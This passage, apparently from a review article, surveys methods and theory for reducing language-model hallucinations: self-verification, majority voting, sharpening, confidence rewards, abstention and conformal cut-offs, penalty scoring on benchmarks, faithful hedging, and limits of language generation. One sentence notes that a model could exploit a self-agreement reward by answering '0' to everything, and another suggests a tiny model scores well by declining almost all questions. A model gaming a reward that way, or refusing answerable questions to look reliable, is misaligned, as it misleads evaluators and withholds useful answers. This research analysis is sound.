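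Most of the improvement on lists came from deleting names. The average number of false names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68 (77%), but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38 (36%). In biographies, the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, while the share that an automatic fact-checker could support rose from 56% to 71%. On average, each biography therefore lost roughly four unsupported facts and half a supported one.

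The method can also recover correct answers. On questions with several short answers, the share of expected answers that the model gave rose from 38% to 46%. Deleting claims could not have raised that share, so the extra questions must have brought out knowledge missing from the first draft.

The check worked better when the model answered the test questions without access to its draft. On the lists, 36% of the final names were right with this method, compared with 29% when the model wrote everything in one pass. Open questions, such as "Where was she born?", also worked better than yes-or-no questions. When a question already contained the claim, the model tended to answer yes, whether or not the claim was true.

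All the answers still came from one model's memory. If the model had learned that Clinton was born in New York, its answer to the test question would have confirmed the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for engineering, where the necessary information is detailed and often changes. When the original question only asks for someone's birthday, the obvious test question is the same question. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's knowledge limits the improvement, and a system with web search did better than theirs on the rarest facts.

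A poor detector can also direct revision at correct answers. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and three of the detectors tended to give correct answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones. A program that used one of those three to choose which answers to rewrite first would start with mostly correct ones.

### Models that reconsider as they reason

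Apart from Cherif's, the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning that revisit earlier steps. This helps when the reasoning makes a check possible, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" and counted the letters correctly. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how well it works for technical facts, using questions about the documents that define internet protocols.

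The analysis covered questions on which the model's answers were consistent across repeated attempts. For 439 questions that it consistently got wrong, its reasoning contained an average of 9.3 explicit reconsiderations, compared with 4.4 for questions it got right. Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" were also more than twice as common. The model corrected or rejected over half of the false claims it had introduced, but its final answer was still wrong.

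The researchers also planted false statements in some questions. In its reasoning, the model corrected or rejected about three quarters of these statements, but its answers consistently rejected the planted error for only 92 of 863 questions. In some cases the model recognized that a statement was false and then invented more facts to fit it. In another test, the researchers edited the reasoning to correct an error partway through, which reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases.

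Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucinations. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because difficult questions would probably lead to both more reconsideration and more errors. They also selected answers that were wrong every time, which left out any errors that reflection had fixed. The study does provide evidence that a model trained to reconsider can express a lot of doubt and still repeat the same false answer.

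### Choosing the most frequent answer

A program can also refine an answer by sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one, a method known as self-consistency that requires no criticism. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems. Accuracy was 76.7% with one answer per problem, 82.5% with three, and 88.2% with nine. Two rounds of debate among three copies of the model also took nine responses but reached only 83.0%.

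Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question and the right one comes up 60% of the time. The majority of nine samples is then right 73% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. But if the right answer comes up 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right only 27% of the time, and the figure approaches zero with more samples.

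In the example of 100 questions, voting corrects none of the model's errors. When the model guesses, its answers are spread over four wrong ones, so voting always picks a wrong answer. The vote is unanimous on the 10 questions where the model repeats the same error. In practice, a model's guesses sometimes include the right answer, but voting selects it only if it is the most common.

### Sharpening what the model already prefers

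Developers can train a model to give its preferred answer more often, instead of choosing among samples each time. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this "sharpening". They start by asking why such training has sometimes improved results, even though a model that learns only from its own outputs can't gain information it didn't already have.

Their explanation is that a model can contain a good answer that is hard to reach by writing one token at a time. Suppose 60% of a model's answers start with token A and 40% with token B. The answers that start with A split evenly among four endings, so each has a probability of 15%, while B always leads to the same ending. The most probable complete answer therefore starts with B and has a probability of 40%. But a program that always takes the most probable next token starts with A and produces an answer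 with a probability of only 15%.

A program can easily compute the probability of a complete answer, even if finding the most probable answer is hard. So it can draw many samples, keep the most probable one, and train the model to produce it directly. Huang, Block and colleagues tested the selection step with 50 samples on six tasks and seven models, and it often gave better results than taking the most probable token at every step. For one small model, correct solutions to mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than wrong ones, as the method requires.

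Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, by rewarding the model for answers to which it originally gave a high probability. If π(y | x) is the original probability of answer y to question x, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible result of this training is

new probability of y ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose the model gives 3 July a probability of 50%, 15 June 30% and 1 January 20%. With β = 0.5, training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 78%, 17% and 5%. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 11 and 3 July rises to 99.6%. The dates' ranking by probability never changes, and the formula doesn't depend on which date is true.

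All three dates are wrong for Adam Kalai's birthday, so this training only makes the model repeat one of them. With β = 0.1, semantic entropy falls from 1.03 nats to about 0.02, so a detector that looks for disagreement among answers would now miss an error it used to flag. If 3 July were right, the same training would have helped, because the model would consistently give a correct answer that it previously gave only some of the time.

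This method can only promote answers that appear in the model's samples. If the model's most probable answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it appears about once in 1,000 samples. Huang, Block and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the average of 1/π(y* | x) over questions, where y* is the most probable answer. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least about as fast as this coefficient. Methods that explore unlikely answers can sometimes need fewer samples. The paper's guarantees concern how often the trained model gives y*, which may be wrong.

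### Confidence as a reward

Researchers have tried several rewards that need no answer key. Some are higher when the model gives its own tokens higher probabilities. Others are based on several sampled answers to the same problem. Each answer that matches the most frequent one gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed both kinds in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and concluded that they sharpen the model's initial preferences.

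In the experiments, accuracy first rose and then fell with every such reward. The methods differed only in when accuracy began to fall, which depended mostly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness, rather than on technical choices in the training. A reward for agreement can also be exploited, because a model that answered "0" to every problem would always agree with itself and receive the full reward.

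Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preference was wrong on every problem. He and colleagues therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small, specific set of problems. They also found that training on incorrect majority votes could still improve reasoning, which is surprising if sharpening only entrenches the model's existing preferences. One possible explanation is that the training improves general habits, such as finishing a calculation, which help on other problems even when the rewarded answer is wrong.

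The most promising results came from rewarding answers that passed a check instead of answers in which the model was confident. In this experiment, He and colleagues had the model verify its own solutions on tasks where verifying is easier than solving. Performance kept improving without the collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. The approach depends on verifying being easier, which is often true in mathematics but usually not when the task is to recall an arbitrary fact.

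Their experiments cover tasks with verifiable answers, so the effect of these rewards on factual recall is less certain. In the example of 100 questions, if training rewards agreement, the model may settle on one of the four wrong answers for each of the 20 questions where it guesses. It would still get 70 questions right, but all 30 errors would now be consistent. The AUROC of a detector based on agreement would fall from 0.83 to 0.5, because training would have removed the disagreement that exposed the guesses.

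## What it costs to withhold doubtful answers

A system that can't correct a doubtful answer can withhold it. In the example of 100 questions, a model that answers only when its samples agree withholds its 20 guesses and still gives all 70 of its right answers. With real models, the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, so withholding errors also means withholding some right answers.

### Errors avoided and right answers lost

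The simplest policy is to answer only when the confidence score is above a cut-off. An abstention curve plots the errors withheld against the right answers withheld at each cut-off, showing how many right answers the model must withhold to reduce errors by a given amount.

Yona and colleagues simulated such a curve for a model that gets 25% of 25,000 questions wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published data, and adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect. The AUROC was 0.71, and cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. For an AUROC of 0.85, they put the loss of right answers at about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95, far higher than any they found reported for questions that depend on knowledge.

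Their two distributions have simple formulas. If the cut-off on the original scores is c, then

share of right answers withheld = c^1.8

share of wrong answers still given = (1 − c)^1.3

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 questions. At the 5% target they give a loss of 54%, close to the simulated 52%.

| Wrong answers given | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong share of the answers given |
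|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 750 | 0 | 25% |
| 200 | 723 | 27 | 22% |
| 150 | 651 | 99 | 19% |
| 100 | 530 | 220 | 16% |
| 50 | 345 | 405 | 13% |
| 10 | 110 | 640 | 8% |

Withholding enough answers to remove the first 50 errors also removes 27 right answers, and going from 50 errors to 10 removes another 235. The 5% target is for errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declined. At that target, the last column shows that about one in eight of the answers the model still gives is wrong. By the same formulas, a user who wanted only 5% of the given answers to be wrong would lose about 97% of the right ones.

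These figures depend on the simulated distributions, because scores with the same AUROC can have quite different curves. Suppose a score has only two values, and 62% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones get the high value. Its AUROC is 0.71, and rejecting every low-scoring answer reaches the 5% target but loses 38% of the right answers. Now suppose instead that 42% of the wrong answers get the low value and all other answers get the high one. The AUROC is again 0.71, but rejecting the low group loses no right answers and leaves errors at 14.5%. The only way to reach 5% is then to reject about two thirds of the high group at random, which loses about two thirds of the right answers.

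Results from real models suggest that the first part of the reduction can be cheaper than in the simulation. Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The table gives shares of all questions. (The shares of wrong answers follow from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report.)

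| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For Gemini and GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the errors and 14% of the right answers. In the simulation, removing the same share of errors would have removed 38% of the right answers. Of the answers that passed the check, 13% were still wrong for Gemini, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok and 37% for Claude.

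### Conformal guarantees

Someone has to choose the cut-off, and conformal methods do this in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), which Kalai and colleagues cite, applies the idea to language models. A basic version for single answers has three steps:

1. Collect n questions of the kind that users will ask, let the model answer them, and label each answer right or wrong.
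2. Choose the lowest cut-off for which (number of wrong answers above it + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α, the acceptable error rate.
3. Answer a new question only if its score is above that cut-off.

With 999 labelled questions and an α of 5%, at most 49 wrong answers may lie above the cut-off, since (49 + 1)/1,000 is 5%. The extra 1 allows for the model getting the new question wrong. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, any of the 1,000 questions was equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's procedure uses the same kind of argument to limit false alarms instead of errors.

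The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but a conformal method then withholds many correct answers, because it chooses a point on the abstention curve without improving the curve. Suppose a model is wrong 25% of the time and its scores are random numbers. To limit wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the method must decline about 80% of questions, including 80% of those the model would have answered correctly. With the scores that Yona and colleagues simulated, it would withhold about half of the correct answers.

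The labels are needed because the scores alone don't show how many of the answers above a cut-off are wrong. A model might give 95% confidence to 1,000 answers whether 50 of them are false or 500 are. The labelled questions also have to resemble the new ones. If someone calibrates a system in March on questions about mayors, the guarantee no longer holds in September, after some of the mayors have left office.

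The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose the system gives wrong answers to 1% of questions about well-known subjects, which make up 90% of the calibration set, and to 41% of questions about obscure subjects, which make up the other 10%. The average is 5%, as guaranteed, but a user who asks only about obscure subjects will get wrong answers to 41% of their questions.

For longer texts, a conformal method can delete doubtful claims instead of declining to answer. Someone labels every claim in a set of sample texts as true or false and notes the highest confidence score of any false claim in each text. With 99 texts and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest of these scores. The method then deletes every claim in a new text that scores at or below the cut-off. If the new text resembles the sample texts, there is at least a 90% chance that no false claim remains.

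This target is hard to meet because a single false claim with a high score is enough to make a text fail. Suppose every text makes eight true claims and two false ones, with scores drawn independently from the simulated distributions. Meeting the 90% target would remove about 82% of the true claims, leaving one or two claims out of ten. An 80% target would still remove about 70% of the true claims, though a better score would preserve more of them.

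### Charging for wrong answers

How high the cut-off should be depends on how bad an error is compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests of language models should settle this by stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

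p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2 (0.7 − 0.3 × 3). Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

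Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, in which a wrong answer carries no penalty and guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They also report on OpenAI's website that, on SimpleQA, the company's o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. On accuracy, o4-mini is two points ahead, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Declining every question would score 0, which is better than either model did.

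The rule can't help a model with errors that its confidence doesn't reveal. In the example of 100 questions, with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model scores −20 if it answers everything (70 − 30 × 3) and 40 if it answers only when its samples agree (70 − 10 × 3). With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9, and answering only when the samples agree scores −20 (70 − 10 × 9). Only 87.5% of those answers are right, which is below the 90% threshold, so the model scores best by answering no questions and withholding its 70 right answers along with the wrong ones.

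In the peer-reviewed version of their argument, Kalai and colleagues tested the same four models on "open rubric" questions, which include the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. The models declined to answer more often when the stated threshold was higher. With a penalty of 1, for instance, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included the rule. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero unless they used the consistency check, so they were still answering far too often.

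The consistency check lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised their scores at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the procedure chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is not evidence for abstention. The check also raised all four scores when Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without announcing it. A penalty can therefore reward caution even when the prompt doesn't mention it, but announcing it lets the same model guess more readily on one question and abstain more readily on the next.

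Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that abstains well in these tests may not do so in ordinary use. Their three categories of right, wrong and declined also leave out hedged answers and treat all errors alike, though a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. The experiment shows only which scores favour a cautious model. Developers would probably build more cautious models if leaderboards changed, since they compete on these scores, but nobody has tested this.

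Some evaluations now penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues trace a "net score", which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a similar rule in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the company's widely quoted Intelligence Index included a test of recalling facts without guessing. That comes close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because the penalty now affects a headline score instead of appearing only in a specialized test. However, a penalty of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5, so a model that is right slightly more than half the time still gains points by answering, which is too lenient for medicine or law.

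### How current models trade accuracy against abstention

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas and colleagues, 2025) is another benchmark of short factual questions. Yona and colleagues plotted its results for a range of leading models. Most of the models declined few questions and made many errors. Those that made few errors declined often and gave fewer right answers. No model gave many right answers and few wrong ones. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't distinguish the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

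Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark scores models from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43.

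If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the index and the accuracy are enough to calculate the percentages of wrong and withheld answers. The table shows the results for five models from 2026, based on figures that Artificial Analysis published in spring, summer and September.

| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
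|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but scored 13 points lower, because it answered many questions that Gemini declined. The other models differ mostly in their share of right answers, which ranges from 55% to 67%, while wrong answers stay between 22% and 24%. Claude Fable 5.1's shares of right and wrong answers were both two points higher than Claude Fable 5's, which left its index unchanged. These figures fit Yona and colleagues' claim that factual accuracy has improved mainly because models encode more facts, not because they have become better at recognizing which facts they lack.

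GPT-6 Astra may be a partial exception. Its accuracy isn't among the top three, so it is at most 65%. With an index of 44, that means at most about 21% of its answers were wrong. But a difference of one or two points is too small to draw a conclusion from, and Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, on which scores may differ.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which ranks models quite differently. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%, and none of the models in the table was in the top three. A model that small can't know much, so it presumably achieves this rate by declining almost everything, which is of little use to someone who wants an answer.

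### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to abstain instead of adding a check afterwards. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model. They first had each model try every question five times and compared its answers with the answer key. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

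Training a model to imitate the correct decisions often damaged its ability to solve the questions. Models trained to output only the label "solve" or "delegate" kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Having the model write a rationale before the decision prevented most of this loss. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its decision matched the label, prevented all of it and usually produced the best decisions.

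The gains should be compared with the results of trying every question. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on rationales from a stronger model chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions, almost exactly the share it could solve (81.8%). Yet only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to try were right, so it would have done better by trying every question. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time, a modest improvement over always trying.

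Reinforcement learning also compared well with detectors that sample answers, and it didn't have to generate any answers first. On a measure that weights the two kinds of decision equally and has a maximum of 1, it scored 0.80 in mathematics for this model, against 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. In science, where more of the difficulty lies in recalling facts, its scores for the six models were lower, between 0.57 and 0.69. The experiments don't cover obscure facts such as birthdays. A decision to solve means that the model can probably reach the answer, but its next attempt may still be wrong.

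For factual recall, the results are less encouraging. The model that Cheang and colleagues trained to decline also refused many questions it had previously answered correctly. Yona and colleagues describe research in which models learned to report deliberate violations of their instructions but not hallucinations. They attribute the difference to the lack of any internal signal that marks a hallucination as an error. They also cite several studies in which training a model to reason at length made it less likely to abstain.

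### Answering with a hedge

Yona and colleagues argue that models should neither withhold doubtful answers nor state them flatly, but give them with a hedge that matches the model's own uncertainty. They call this faithful uncertainty. To measure it, they ask the model the same question k times and define its confidence in an answer A as

conf(A) = 1 − (number of the k answers that contradict A)/k

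A language model then estimates how decisive the wording of each claim A is. This score, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give to A from the wording alone. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average difference between dec(A) and conf(A) across its claims.

If a model gives 3 July as a birthday in five of ten answers and other dates in the rest, its confidence in 3 July is 0.5. If a reader would take the reply "The birthday is 3 July" as certain, its faithfulness is only 0.5. "It might be 3 July, but I'm about as likely to be wrong" would score close to 1. Current models mostly score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure that gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A model whose wording had nothing to do with its confidence would score 0.5 on that version.

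The goal is achievable without a reference. A program can sample more answers to find out whether the model would name Ana Ruiz as mayor again, even though whether she is still mayor depends on events that left no trace in the model. The argument that no reference-free detector can catch every false statement therefore doesn't apply to a hedge that only describes the model's own consistency.

Hedging also keeps answers that abstention would discard. In the simulation, scaled to 1,000 questions, the strict cut-off leaves 360 right and 50 wrong answers and withholds 390 right and 200 wrong ones. A model that hedged those 590 answers instead would give them all to the user, and about two thirds would be right. Hedged answers are useful to someone who can check them, such as a doctor who can order a test. They are less useful to a program that needs one date to fill in a form, or to a reader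 who finds a hedge in every other sentence. Yona and colleagues reply to the worry about too many hedges that a model can hedge only particular claims, such as a single date.

They propose using "hallucination" only for confident errors, not hedged ones. On that definition, hedging cuts hallucinations in the simulation from 250 to 50 without losing any right answers. The definition is useful, since readers are better off when warned about the other 200 errors. But the text still contains 250 false answers, so comparing the new figure of 50 with an old count of all errors would exaggerate the progress.

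The 50 errors that the model states without a hedge are the same 50 that pass the cut-off. Yona and colleagues accept these errors as "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove. In the example of 100 questions, a perfectly faithful model would state 80 answers without a hedge, and 10 of those would be false, as many as under abstention. It would hedge its 20 guesses, all of which are wrong, so in this case hedging would only add false suggestions.

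Readers may also misread a hedge. "I'm 50% sure it's 3 July" sounds like an estimate of the chance that the date is right, but a faithful hedge reflects how often the model gives that date. If a model gives 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday half the time, a 50% hedge is faithful even though the date is wrong. The chance and the frequency match only if the model's consistency is calibrated to its accuracy, and calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another.

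Teaching a model to hedge faithfully is also difficult. Training examples must mark which answers to hedge, but that depends on which facts the model has learned, and this changes during training. An example that trains the model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it has since learned makes its hedging less faithful. The later stages of training also tend to make models overconfident. A model may also learn to imitate the style of hedging, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name, whether or not its answers vary. Yona and colleagues report promising early results from prompting, further training and adjusting internal states, but they regard the problem as open.

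## Does less falsehood mean less variety and invention?

A model that abstains when uncertain makes fewer false statements but also gives fewer right answers. A generator that writes freely could similarly avoid falsehood by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements. A central question in the theory of language generation is whether a generator must be this narrow to avoid falsehood. The theory began with *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). Karbasi and colleagues later used much the same setting to study detectors.

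### Producing valid strings without identifying the language

In this theory, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements of some kind. An adversary picks one language, K, from a numbered list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string not yet revealed. The generator gets no feedback on whether its output belongs to K. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its outputs are in K from some step onwards.

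Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list, even an infinite one, as long as it can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. The result is surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that, for most interesting infinite lists, no learner can work out which candidate is K.

Suppose each candidate is a set of evenly spaced integers that continues forever, either upwards only or in both directions. If the adversary reveals 5 and 12, the generator can safely output 19, 26 and 33, because every candidate that contains 5 and 12 also contains those. This holds whether the spacing is 7 or 1, and whether or not K includes negative numbers.

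A learner that has to name K can fail forever on the same list. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If one of these guesses never comes, the adversary continues upwards forever, and the learner's guesses stay wrong. Otherwise every integer eventually appears, so K is the set of all integers, and the learner has named the wrong set infinitely many times.

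For other lists, the generator needs a more careful method than using the first candidate that contains every revealed string. That method fails if a candidate listed before K is too large. If K is the even numbers and the first candidate is all positive integers, no revealed string will rule that candidate out, and the generator may output odd numbers forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator instead looks for "critical" candidates. A candidate is critical if it contains every revealed string and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them all. At step t, the generator examines the first t candidates and outputs an unrevealed string from the last critical one. In the table, the candidates are, in order, the positive integers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and K is the even numbers.

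| Step | Adversary reveals | Last critical candidate | Output | In K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | positive integers | 1 | no |
| 2 | 24 | multiples of 3 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 8 | even numbers | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | multiples of 4 | 16 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | even numbers | 6 | yes |

The method works because only finitely many candidates come before K on the list. If one of them doesn't contain all of K, the adversary eventually reveals a string that the candidate lacks, which rules it out. Once all such candidates are ruled out, K is a subset of every earlier candidate that remains, so K is critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of K, so the generator can then safely use the last critical candidate, although it never detects that it has reached this point.

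In this setting, generating without hallucinating is easier than detecting hallucinations. When no learner can identify K, Karbasi and colleagues' theorem rules out a detector that reliably determines whether a generator hallucinates, but a generator can still stop hallucinating.

### The cost in breadth

At step 4 in the table, the generator outputs only multiples of 4, although every even number is valid. On an infinite list, it may keep moving to ever sparser subsets of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They leave open whether a generator has to lose breadth to become reliable.

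Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that less falsehood usually does mean less breadth, if breadth means complete coverage. They require that the generator eventually be able to output every unrevealed string of K and nothing else. If a generator achieved this, a learner could test more and more strings to see whether the generator can output them, treating revealed strings as ones it can, and name the first candidate that matches the results. Each candidate before K that differs from K does so on at least one string, so the learner would eventually settle on K. But for most lists of candidates, no learner can identify K in this way, so no such generator exists.

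The argument requires determining whether the generator can output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this is possible for every program that writes one token at a time, which includes language models. They also show that complete coverage without error remains impossible for the same lists when the examples are drawn at random from K instead of ordered by an adversary. Valid generation without complete coverage is easier, since the probability of error can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

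*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows that there is a list of languages on which every generator fails, even one whose possible outputs nobody can determine. The paper also defines an easier task, in which the generator may still make finitely many errors after the examples stop, and strings it produced earlier count towards its coverage.

Their list contains the set of all integers and, for each number i, the set of integers from −i up. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator, if left to run alone, would output only finitely many negative numbers. This must eventually happen, because K might be the integers from 0 up. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues until the generator would output only finitely many numbers below −1, then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is the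 set of all integers. Yet at infinitely many points, the generator would have left out infinitely many integers if it had been left to run alone.

Allowing a single error can make a large difference. Suppose K is either all integers or all integers except one. A generator that ignores the adversary and outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on will cover all of K and make at most one error. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no generator for these candidates can meet Kalavasis and colleagues' stricter requirement that its possible outputs eventually match K exactly.

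### How much a reliable generator can cover

Complete coverage is a severe test, because a generator fails if it misses one string out of infinitely many. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures breadth by degree instead. Put the strings of K in a fixed order, and let O be the set of strings that the generator ever outputs. The lower density of O is

lim inf as n → ∞ of (number of the first n strings of K that are in O)/n

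When K is the positive integers, a generator that outputs only the powers of 10 never runs out of valid strings, but its density is 0. It covers only seven of the first million integers, and that share shrinks toward 0 as the range grows. The original algorithm can produce sets this sparse.

A better algorithm avoids this while making only finitely many errors. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a generator can reach a lower density of one half for every numbered list of languages. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal half of the language's strings first, and the generator may not repeat them. By this measure, reliability hardly reduces breadth.

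The conflict between avoiding falsehood and keeping breadth returns when breadth is measured locally. An average over the first n strings can hide long gaps. For example, missing 1,000 consecutive strings after the first million lowers the average by only about 0.1 percentage points, even if those strings cover an entire subject. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore examines how broadly an algorithm can generate for each collection.

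The conflict between avoiding falsehood and keeping variety also returns when output has a deadline. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) considers generators that must produce preferred strings in time. Strong impossibility results apply to generators that must stop making errors, but one allowed to hallucinate at a low rate can have useful guarantees on both coverage and error.

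### Collections that force a certain rate of error

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow errors to continue forever and limit only how often they occur. They define the hallucination rate as the limit superior of Wₜ/t, where Wₜ is the number of wrong outputs in the first t steps. This is roughly the highest error rate to which the generator keeps returning. They prove that for every β with 0 < β ≤ 1, some collection of languages permits generation at rate β but no lower.

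A simple version of their construction gives a rate of one half. It uses an endless tree in which every node holds two strings and has three branches. Each language follows one path down the tree and contains both strings at every node on the path. When the adversary reveals one of a node's strings, the generator can safely output the other. When the adversary reveals the second string, the generator must guess a string further down. The adversary can then choose a branch from which the generator has output nothing, which makes the guess wrong. The generator is wrong at every second step, and no method does better. These forced errors resemble wrong birthdays, because the strings already revealed don't help predict the next branch.

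Larger nodes make the errors rarer. If a node at depth i holds i strings, the generator has to guess only once per node, so it makes at most about 1,400 errors in the first million steps. Its hallucination rate approaches zero, although the errors never stop. At the other extreme, K can be any infinite set of positive integers. The adversary can then always reveal a number larger than all previous ones, including the generator's outputs, so the generator never produces a correct string.

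These forced errors occur only in collections too large to put in a numbered list, such as all endless paths down the tree. For any numbered list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes finitely many errors, so its hallucination rate is zero. The languages that computer programs can describe fit in a numbered list, because the programs can be numbered. The 50% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a language model must be wrong.

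Making more errors doesn't always let a generator cover more of a language. For any error rate β above 0 and any density α up to one half, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve exactly that combination but can't improve either measure by sacrificing the other.

### From worst cases to trained models

Kalavasis and colleagues count every string that a generator could output, however rarely. A standard language model gives every token some probability, so it can output any string unless the sampling routine removes unlikely tokens. By their definition, such a model has complete breadth and also hallucinates, even if it makes a false statement only once in a trillion answers. Their theorem therefore sets no minimum frequency of false statements. Kalai and Vempala's bound does set a minimum, but it needs assumptions about the training data.

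A guarantee "in the limit" also puts no bound on how many examples are needed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may need arbitrarily many if the adversary chooses an unhelpful order. Charikar and Pabbaraju give another algorithm for which the number of distinct examples needed depends on K and the list, but not on the order. But a training collection is finite, and the theorem does not establish that it is large enough.

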